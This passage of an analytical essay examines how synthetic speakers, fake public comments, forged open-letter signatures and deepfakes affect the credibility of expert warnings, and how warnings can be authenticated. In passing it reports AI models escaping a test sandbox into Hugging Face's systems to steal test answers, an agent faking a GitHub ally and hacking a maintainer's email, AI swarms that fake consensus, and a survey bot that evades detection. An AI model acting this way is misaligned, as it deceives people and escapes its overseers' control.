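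*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the statement. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer standards, and independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately because of separate, private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

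All of these speakers were real. The confusion arose because organisations said different things about different discoveries while keeping the details secret. Such confusion can arise without deepfakes or a general loss of trust.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the warning more credible two days before the companies' statement. As Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on Thursday, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to Monday's research. He would not name the algorithms, and referred journalists to the NSA when asked who had made the discovery.

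How much the British agency's agreement added depends on Goldman's condition. The agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If its own cryptographers then examined the mathematics, they might have caught a mistake, so their agreement is evidence that the weaknesses exist. If the agency was only passing on the American assessment, it would have said the same thing whether or not the assessment was right. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody had checked, but it doesn't show who did.

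Even a confirmation that only repeated the American view would have helped show that the announcement was not forged. Goldman's follower gives no further reason to think the guru is right, but can reliably report what the guru said. Anyone who suspected on Wednesday that the NSA's announcement was fake had much less reason to suspect it after a named British official discussed it with journalists.

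The two companies say they made their discoveries separately. If true, this would also be strong evidence, because two teams are less likely to make the same mistake independently. But readers' only source for this is a joint statement, which the companies wrote after consulting the government on what to disclose. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses.

AI companies have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since a model that can find flaws in the internet's cryptography brings them prestige. But Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. That would be a lot of work for an invented danger, and outsiders may eventually be able to see whether the companies have done it.

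A reader who could not follow the mathematics therefore had fairly good grounds to believe the warning, but those grounds came almost entirely from official websites, named officials and costly commitments rather than from evidence about cryptography. A lone researcher with the same discovery and the same good reason to keep the details secret would have had almost none of this support. If an unknown cryptographer released a video announcing a serious weakness but refused to say where it was, the video would look exactly like one a deceiver could make in an afternoon.

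## Faked public support and opposition

An expert warning can fail even if nobody doubts the expert. In June 2025, the board that regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles considered rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The board rejected them by seven votes to five, after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them through an advocacy platform called CiviClick. Some of the supposed senders later said they had not written, so the dispute is about how many people really sent emails.

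### When numbers are evidence

Ten experts who agree are evidence about a danger, while ten residents who agree are evidence about what residents want. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of residents oppose a rule. The official asks ten residents, chosen at random, and all ten oppose it. Each answer is 1.5 times as likely if 60% oppose the rule as if 40% do, so together they favour the first possibility by

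1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

The official should now be 98% confident that most residents oppose the rule. If one resident gave all ten answers under different names, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1, or 60%. More answers from that resident would not change this.

Identically worded messages can come from many people. If 10,000 people each agree to send the same form letter, they contribute one argument but 10,000 opinions, like the signers of an open letter about AI. But one person who sends 10,000 differently worded letters under other people's names expresses only one opinion.

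Even genuine comments are a poor guide to what most people think, because people choose whether to send them. The 20,000 emails amount to about 0.1% of the district's residents, so most residents could have favoured the rules even if every email was real. A genuine comment does show that somebody cared enough to write. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, says in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that government relies on this effort as a signal, and that AI can reduce it to zero.

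### The Southern California emails

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology, reports that Klink did not answer questions about who paid. CiviClick's chief executive said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region. About one in 25 of them would have had to agree to send a message to account for the campaign's total.

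The district's staff became suspicious because most agenda items attract only a handful of comments. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his staff had drafted. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different names. The shared address is weaker evidence, since a platform that sends emails for its users might also use one address for genuine senders.

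Staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. If those five were a random sample, the share of emails sent without the named sender's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The people who replied probably weren't a random sample, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply. Suppose one email in 20 was unauthorised, and the people named on those were ten times as likely to answer. About a third of the replies would then be denials, and there would be a more than 20% chance of getting at least three denials in five replies. Some people may also have agreed to send a message and forgotten. The replies are good evidence that something went wrong with a few emails, but almost no evidence of how many were affected overall.

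A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four said they had not sent emails. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports this, and also that CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages. The company sells tools that use AI to personalise letters, but its chief executive told Takemura that it had not used them in this campaign.

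Later accounts left out much of this uncertainty. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments", although the original investigation said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. California local government associations told legislators in writing that "many" people had denied signing on, although the district had found three.

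Whether people consented to an email sent in their name matters more than whether AI wrote it. An AI-drafted email expresses a person's own opinion if they approved it, but not if a campaign used their name without asking. The same is true of an email written by a human.

No official inquiry seems to have settled the matter. Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, but Takemura found in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun. The district's own check was inconclusive, and Planning Magazine reported in June that the district had still not definitively concluded that AI generated the comments and was considering a system that would require human verification.

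It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the result. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he said so in a sponsored article, where he had reason to exaggerate. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* (2026), an observer of the meeting recalls that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One member said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". However, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many people at the meeting worried about the cost. Two of the seven opponents would have had to vote the other way for the rules to pass, and nobody has shown whether the emails influenced that many.

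The evidence of impersonation is better in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering similar rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the letters submitted in their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rules, though neither has explained what the money was for. The regulator's staff noted the apparent local opposition and recommended a one-year delay. If the letters contributed to that recommendation, a campaign may not need thousands of letters to influence officials who usually hear from very few people.

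### What predates generative AI

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on whether to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring certain traffic. Investigators later found that about 18 million were fake. One college student who supported net neutrality had submitted millions of them. Broadband companies that opposed the rules had paid for a campaign that used the names of millions of real people, some of them dead (Techdirt, *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies*, 2023). New York's attorney general fined several of the firms that supplied the names.

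People could fake public support or opposition without a language model, and sometimes without even writing comments. Until September 2026, a person who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov, the US government's website for public comments, could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a proposal with 310 comments and raised the count to more than a million by the next day. They also found a maintenance order for a single aircraft model that listed 656,575 comments received but only four posted. They could not prove that somebody had inflated the number, but could think of no other explanation. Journalists had reported some 500,000 comments on another proposal when the true figure was about 164,000.

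Generative AI removes one of the main ways of catching fake comment campaigns. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, regulators uncovered fake comments in 2017 only because hundreds of thousands were strikingly similar. A language model can give each invented commenter a different age, worry and writing style for almost nothing.

In *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials would notice that emails were written by AI. In 2020, they sent about 35,000 emails on six political issues to some 7,200 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the others, using human letters as examples. On three issues, legislators replied about equally often to both kinds. On the other three, they replied less often to the AI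 emails, but only by about two percentage points on average.

GPT-3 was much weaker than current models, so the small gap would probably be smaller today. But a reply is a limited measure of success, because an assistant may answer every letter politely without changing the legislator's view. Kreps and Kriner did not test whether the emails affected votes. A reply can also expose a fake. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

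A more elaborate campaign could develop its fake speakers over months. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations and work towards a shared goal. The agents could join an online community, learn how its members talk, and adjust their arguments based on what gets a response. People often judge which opinions are normal by what those around them seem to think, so a fake majority could persuade some to change their views and others to keep quiet.

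This differs from the 2017 campaign because the personas could influence real people, whose genuine comments would then reflect an invented consensus. Checking the commenters' identities would not reveal this influence. Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat that current technology makes feasible, but they do not measure how many such groups exist or how well they work.

### Believing too much or too little

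Fake opinions can mislead officials, or officials can dismiss real opinions because they might be fake. Suppose 300 residents write in favour of a safety rule and 200 write against it, and a company adds 400 letters against it that the official cannot tell from real ones.

| How the official counts | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine letters only | 300 | 200 |
| Every letter at full weight | 300 | 600 |
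| Every letter at half weight | 150 | 300 |
| No letters at all | 0 | 0 |

Giving every letter less weight doesn't help, because opponents still appear to outnumber supporters by two to one. Ignoring all the letters removes the false majority, but it also discards the views of the 300 supporters. Either approach would benefit a company that expected to lose an honest count.

Dylan Plummer, the Sierra Club campaigner who has pressed for an investigation, told Planning Magazine that genuine comments will lose credibility along with fake ones as AI comments become more common. This is plausible, but no study seems to have measured whether officials now give genuine comments less weight. An official who dislikes residents' comments could also use this doubt to dismiss them, much as some politicians dismiss real recordings as deepfakes.

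California considered a law against fake participation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) quotes the First Amendment Coalition's concern that an agency could declare a person to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Oakland Privacy, another opponent, said that people may comment under an alias at local meetings, so checking who is real could violate their privacy. The committee responded with amendments that protect people who use AI to help them participate, for example because of a disability.

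The governor signed the law in September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. People may use AI for their own comments if the volume is reasonable for one person. The ban would not cover a firm that put residents' names on a form letter without using AI, although other laws might. Agencies may use verification tools to look for AI content, but the committee describes those tools as covering images, audio and video, and most public comments are text.

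### Asking people directly

A survey is a better way to find out what the public wants. If researchers choose 1,000 residents at random and all answer honestly, the result will usually be within about three percentage points of the truth. A lobbying firm cannot add 20,000 people to the sample. In practice, many people don't answer, which makes surveys less accurate, but researchers at least know whom they asked.

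Public meetings were unrepresentative long before AI. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 Californian cities which found that people who speak at hearings are older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbours. Sanchez considers a ballot perhaps the most verified form of public comment, since each registered voter counts once. But a yes-or-no vote is poorly suited to setting a noise limit or choosing a water source.

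AI can also answer surveys, especially online ones that pay participants small amounts. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. The number was small because the candidates were nearly tied. Reversing a 60% to 40% split in a survey of 1,000 people would take more than 200 fake answers.

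Researchers can make it harder for one operator to pose as hundreds of residents by mailing survey invitations to randomly chosen addresses and accepting only one reply to each. Someone who receives an invitation could still let a chatbot fill in the answers. Such surveys also take longer and cost more, so a small agency may not be able to run one for every rule.

Surveys also rarely reveal technical flaws in a rule, whereas a single well-informed comment can. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that American federal law focuses on the substance of the arguments and does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency that can check a claim about heater costs has less need to know who made it. Yet some agencies are using AI to produce the kind of tally that fakes distort most. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to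 judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal, according to Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Schneier, in *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments*, suggests using AI to find the few comments that contain something new. A deceiver would then have less to gain from sending thousands of letters.

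## Calls for AI oversight

An official who reads thousands of comments can ignore the names and look for good arguments, but people who read an open letter about AI rarely can. The letter is short and its claims are hard to check, so they look at who signed it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, observed that "the names are the story" when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build ways of slowing AI down.

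According to premise 5, calls for AI oversight are among the warnings described in premise 4, which lose credibility when people doubt who is speaking. If that is right, false signatures should seriously harm open letters, and organisers should have difficulty authenticating the real ones.

### How organisers checked signatures

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that early signatures were forged for OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Xi's entry misspelled "People's Republic of China". The forgers didn't need AI, because they could sign by typing a name into a web form.

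The institute had trouble keeping fake signatures off the letter. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, writes that the names of Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the letter was public. An officer of the institute told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that it had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. The institute stopped adding names to the public list, which had passed 1,100, until it could catch up on checking signatures.

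Altman's false signature was especially misleading because a real one would have meant he was asking his own company to stop work on its next model. A competitor of OpenAI might sign such a letter whether or not it believed in the danger, so its signature would be weaker evidence of real concern. Signatures that go against the signer's interests are the strongest evidence on a list, so forgers have the most reason to fake them.

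Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". That was an overreaction, since journalists could ask the signers. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed. The institute's president vouched for the signatures of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, but this was weaker confirmation because the institute's own checks had just failed. Bengio soon confirmed his support by defending the letter at a press conference.

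The Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking for signatures. Every published signature has to pass an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and a staff review. The institute labels a signature "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or the signer has publicly declared support online. Readers can check a public declaration themselves, but they have to rely on the institute to confirm direct contact.

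In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The organisers required signers to confirm their signatures through a work email address. This made forgery harder, but some genuine signers overlooked the confirmation email, and others used addresses that did not show who they were, so staff had to investigate those addresses individually. Supporters complained that people who had signed could not see their names on the list, and some of these supporters came to trust the organisers less.

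A work email address shows only that someone controls an account at a university or company. Field reports that in Christiano's example, the Claude agent that created a fake ally on GitHub also hacked the code maintainer's email. An attacker with that access could pass an email check in the victim's name, at least until the victim noticed.

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* counted just over 200 signers on the first evening, and Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, about half of them anonymous. The organisers had to check employees who wanted to stay anonymous, so they asked everyone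 for proof of employment. They promised to delete anonymous signers' personal data within 24 hours.

The largest letter from AI company staff is Pacing the Frontier (2026), which Stan described. Its signers warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research and advance faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on the first day and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

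Readers could check the most important names without relying on the organisers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an official Anthropic statement confirming that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, and many signers explained their reasons in public posts. A forger would have had to fake all of this as well as the signatures. There seems to have been no scandal over false names like the one in 2023.

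One signer in the named group appeared only as "Roon", the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee well known on social media. Roon said the organisers had received a real name but thought the pseudonym was cooler. For people who have read Roon's posts for years, the pseudonym is probably more informative than the legal name would be, because they can judge Roon's record. Other readers learn only that the organisers accepted the signer as an OpenAI employee.

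The list is also weak evidence of what most AI workers think, so the signers' knowledge matters more than their number. By one count that thezvi cites, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Some of the others may have disagreed, and some may not have heard of the letter or preferred to keep quiet.

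### Insiders who cannot give their names

Employees often know more about a company's AI systems than any outsider, but they can lose their jobs for talking about them. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) describes a letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to retaliate against employees who disclose risks. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a letter that accused Amazon of developing AI in ways that would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. The share of employees who sign such letters anonymously varies widely.

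| Letter | Signers | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Right to warn about AI, June 2024 | 13 | About half |
| Amazon employees, November 2025 | Over 1,000 | All |
| Google and OpenAI staff, February 2026 | Over 450 | About half |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 | 24% |

Anonymity was most common when employees criticised their own company, and least common when two of the main employers endorsed the letter. Four letters are too few to establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect if people hide their names for fear of retaliation. It also means the public is least able to check who wrote the warnings that a company most dislikes.

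An organiser can authenticate signers without naming them publicly by checking each employee's badge, adding one to the count and keeping the name secret. Readers then know that a signer works at Google only if they trust the organiser to have checked properly and counted honestly. They also cannot look up an anonymous signer's qualifications, interests or past predictions, which are most of what Goldman would have them examine.

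Deleting the data protects signers from hackers, leaks and court orders, but it also destroys the evidence that the organisers checked the signatures. If 11 of 225 anonymous signatures were false, an outside auditor who checked 50 at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. This check is impossible once the organisers delete the records, so an auditor would have to work alongside them while the signatures came in.

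Journalists who quote unnamed employees are the same kind of intermediary. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Readers had to trust that Axios had spoken to real employees and represented them fairly. Gorrell's article on false signatures also relied on unnamed people who worked in AI. A news organisation usually has more to lose from inventing a source than the organisers of a single letter do, which is a reason to trust it more.

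But a reporter can also be deceived. Axios ended its story about the February letter by inviting AI company staff to get in touch through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protects employees who want to talk, but a synthetic speaker can send a message too, and the text and voice studies suggest that the reporter could not rely on noticing. A meeting in person, or a document that only an employee could have, would be much better evidence, but would put the source at greater risk.

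Insiders may have to withhold their evidence as well as their names. The signers of the 2024 letter said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising their concerns, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that they offered few details. Some were willing to be named, so the complaint was not about whether they were real. Readers have little reason to believe a warning if they don't know who is giving it or what that person has seen, even if every signature is genuine.

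### Whether warnings about AI undermine themselves

Warnings about AI face an objection that warnings about floods or chemicals do not. If AI can imitate anyone, why believe a video in which an expert says so? Written out, the argument is:

1. The speaker in a video claims that AI can convincingly imitate anyone.
2. If the claim is true, the video may be a fake.
3. A video that may be a fake gives no reason to believe what the speaker says.
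4. Therefore, if the claim is true, the video gives no reason to believe it.

The third step is wrong. As with the warnings about drinking water, the possibility that a video is fake usually weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it worthless.

The argument also leaves out that a fake video would support the claim that AI can imitate people if the viewer could not tell it was fake, because AI would have fooled that viewer. A genuine video would support the claim too, by showing that an expert believes it. A human mimic could have made the fake, but that is a much less likely explanation than it was ten years ago. A clumsy fake would not have the same effect, because it would show only that somebody had tried.

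This reasoning applies to only part of most AI warnings. A fake Hinton who warned that AI may escape human control would show that AI can copy his face and voice, but would provide no evidence about whether AI will escape control, because a person could have written the script and told the software what to do.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. For each claim, a genuine video appears with probability 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. A convincing fake appears with probability 0.2, but a fake for the claim about imitation can appear only if that claim is true. Genuine and fake videos never appear together, and the viewer cannot tell them apart.

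| Claim in the video | Belief beforehand | After the video, without fakes | After the video, with fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can convincingly imitate experts | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| AI may escape human control | 10% | 25% | 16% |

Fakes make the first claim more credible and the second less so. For the first, the last column comes from

0.5(0.3 + 0.2) / [0.5(0.3 + 0.2) + 0.5(0.1)] = 83%

For the second, the fakes also appear when the claim is false, which raises the denominator's 0.1 to 0.3 and weakens the evidence. The objection is therefore wrong about the claim it was meant to refute. Fake warnings are still a problem for AI, as they are for drinking water.

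People can also check the first claim without trusting anyone who makes it. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, the deepfake researcher Lyu (2025) argues that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold". Lavan's experiments come close to supporting this for short, clean clips. A sceptic could read them, or clone a friend's voice and play it to the friend's family. A layperson has no similar way to test whether a future system will escape control.

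According to the Canadian radio station CKOM, Hinton said in Toronto that AI-generated videos, voices and images were becoming harder to tell from real ones. He had once hoped to label the fakes, but now thought it more plausible to verify genuine material through a code in it that leads to a website showing the same thing. Someone who accepts Hinton's warning therefore has reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but not to conclude that all warnings are worthless.

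### Doubts about motives and past predictions

Most people who publicly attack AI warnings assume that the speaker is real. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on a *New York Times* podcast, "All of his predictions have been wrong." *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang also called Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

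Huang was appealing to Hinton's track record. A list of failed predictions would be a fair reason to take Hinton less seriously, but it could not show that his 10% estimate is wrong. If the estimate is right, there is still a 90% chance that nothing will happen, and the decades it covers have barely begun. Huang's other objection is harder to answer, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a probability. That objection applies equally to anyone who puts the risk close to zero.

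Huang has a financial interest too, since Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI and could lose a lot of money in a slowdown. But in the same interview, he said that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not release them.

People who work for AI companies face a different accusation. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation for the leading AI companies in November 2026, President Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for example through safety tests that a large company can afford and a new competitor cannot. This accusation depends on knowing that the proposal is Amodei's, so proof that he made it would not answer Sacks and might help him.

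Multiplying confidence in a speaker's identity, competence and honesty leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Amodei wrote a proposal, 90% sure that he is competent and, given that, 50% sure that he is honest about his reasons. The product is about 45%. Perfect authentication would raise it by less than half a percentage point, while increasing the reader's confidence in Amodei's honesty to 80% would raise it to 71%. Readers usually have little doubt about the identity of a well-known person whose statements appear on official websites.

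Agreement between competitors removes some of the suspicion about the signers' motives. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who finds it striking that staff from bitter rivals agree. If Anthropic's employees only wanted to hold back OpenAI, OpenAI's chief scientist would probably not have signed with them. But rivals can share an interest in keeping out newcomers. Many of the signers also work together, read the same internal results and may have signed because a colleague or the chief executive did, so the 533 signatures from Anthropic represent far fewer than 533 independent opinions.

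Shortly before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police or other authorities before OpenAI connected it to its own models. OpenAI had little to gain from embarrassing itself, and Hugging Face had noticed the attack independently, so a reader could believe, without trusting any of the letter's signers, that companies sometimes lose control of their models. The incident does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and the signers' judgement matters more on that question.

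Coverage of the 2023 letter suggests that doubts about its motives and content did more damage than the false signatures, even though the forgeries were newsworthy. VICE mentions the forgeries briefly and devotes most of its article to other criticisms. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Arvind Narayanan objected that the letter exaggerated distant dangers and drew attention away from present ones. The article also describes the institute's links to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the far future, and notes that Musk had given the institute $10 million.

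The letter cited a paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender as evidence of profound risks from AI. Bender replied that the paper was about the harm people do with current language models, not about AI becoming too powerful. Nobody had forged Bender's signature, but the letter relied on the authority of an expert who disagreed with it. A reader who checked only that the paper and its authors were real would not have discovered the disagreement.

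The July 2026 letter met similar suspicion. Thezvi writes that some critics dismissed it as the product of greed or delusion, and that others treated it as a demand to slow down immediately, which it was not. These disputes suggest that doubts about motive, record and content currently discredit AI warnings more than doubts about identity do, at least when the speakers are famous. However, there are only a handful of them, and press coverage would miss readers who ignore a genuine warning because it looks like a deepfake. An experiment could show people the same warning after telling them that it might be fake, that the speaker would profit from regulation, or that the speaker's earlier predictions had failed, and compare how much each message lowered belief.

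### Fakes of AI researchers

Well-documented deepfakes of researchers who warn about AI are hard to find, which may suggest that synthetic speakers are not yet a serious problem for these warnings. There is also little good evidence on how often anyone has used synthetic speakers to campaign for or against AI regulation. The clearest impersonation of an AI researcher in a call for oversight is still LeCun's forged signature, which took a few seconds to type and did not involve a synthetic speaker.

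Academics in other fields have had a much worse time. The OECD's *US Academic Targeted by AI-Generated Deepfake Videos* (2026) describes how Mearsheimer spent months trying to remove hundreds of fake videos from YouTube and TikTok. Futurism's *Fauxvi Loeb* quotes Loeb as saying he had received hundreds of emails about the channel that imitated him, and that YouTube had not fixed the problem despite dozens of reports from him and his fans. Loeb had many attentive fans, but a young safety researcher with a few hundred followers might not hear about a fake for weeks.

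Money probably explains part of the difference. Full Fact found that people imitating David Taylor-Robinson, a professor who studies health inequalities, made him appear to talk about a menopause symptom called "thermometer leg". He is not an expert on the menopause, but his title was enough to help sell supplements. A researcher who studies whether AI systems deceive their developers is less useful for selling supplements. Someone wanting to promote a fake AI investment, or to embarrass a witness before a vote on AI legislation, would have more reason to imitate such a researcher.

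Christopher Doss, whose team tested people on fake climate videos, is quoted in beSpacific's *Scientists are falling victim to deepfake AI video scams* as expecting more deepfakes of scientists, because people who spread misinformation want to control what looks like a trusted source. His prediction is reasonable, and the technology is clearly good enough. But few cases are known, which is evidence against the idea that impersonation has already done much to discredit AI warnings. It is weaker evidence against the effect of general doubt about whether speakers are real, which could make people distrust a genuine AI researcher whom nobody has imitated.

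### Public concern about AI

Surveys also suggest that people are still listening to expert warnings. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This concern is close to what many experts have been warning about, and people hold it at a time when fakes are common.

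These figures rule out the most extreme worry, that doubt about synthetic speakers leaves warnings about AI with no audience. They don't show whether the doubt has done smaller harm, because nobody knows how concerned people would have been without it. The poll's 73% is equally compatible with synthetic speakers having lowered support for the warnings from, for example, 80% or raised it from 65%.

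Public concern about AI could well rise, partly because of the fakes themselves. Someone who hears that criminals cloned a neighbour's voice may become more afraid of AI and also less willing to believe a video of Hinton. A poll would measure the fear but not the disbelief. People also worry about AI for reasons that have little to do with experts, such as a threatened job, a higher electricity bill or a strange conversation with a chatbot.

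People can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. A respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast may believe that companies are hiding the danger or that they are exaggerating it to attract investors, and would give the pollster the same answer either way. To learn whether doubt about speakers weakens calls for oversight, researchers would have to show people a warning, vary how sure they could be of its source, and ask whether they believed it and what they wanted the government to do.

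## Ways to prove who issued a warning

Suppose a national health agency finds a toxic solvent in a children's cough syrup, and its chief medical officer records a video telling parents to stop using the syrup. Two days later, a father who has never heard of the officer receives a copy from a cousin in a family group chat. According to premise 6, no available authentication method repairs the damage that synthetic speakers do to warnings like this one. Five methods might help the father, but they prove different things.

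### Official channels and independent confirmation

The simplest method is to publish the warning on a channel that the speaker controls, such as the agency's website. When the father opens the site, his browser checks its *certificate*, a statement from a company trusted by browser makers that whoever runs the site controls its address. Unless somebody has broken into the site, he knows that the video came from the agency. Hospitals and news organisations can also call the agency and report that the warning is genuine, so a forger would have to deceive several organisations at once.

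Almost any agency or university can do this already. The main weakness is that people have to know the right channel. A forger can get a valid certificate for a lookalike address, because it only confirms who controls that address. Social media badges are meant to identify genuine accounts, but RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta has been "verifying" fake doctors. Confirmation also helps only if somebody actually checked.

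### Digital signatures

An agency can attach a *digital signature* to a video warning so that people can check who issued it without visiting the agency's site. The agency generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign the video, the agency's software computes a *hash*, a number that depends on every bit of the file, and combines it with the private key.

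A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Let the public key be the pair 33 and 3, the private key 7, and the hash 4. The signature is

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The father's phone applies the public key to the signature,

16³ mod 33 = 4

and compares the result with the hash it computes from his copy. The two match. If a forger had changed the name of the syrup, the hash would be different, say 5, and the check would fail. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

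A successful signature check proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the key belongs to the agency. A forger can generate a pair of keys in seconds and publish one under the agency's name. The usual solution is a certificate in which an authority confirms whose key it is. The recipient's phone then has to trust that authority and check whether anyone has since reported the key stolen. Governments can also certify keys for individuals. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) notes that Estonians can sign important contracts with their national ID card, and an Estonian doctor could presumably sign a warning the same way.

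Browsers and phones check signatures constantly without their owners noticing, but probably few people have ever checked one on a video.

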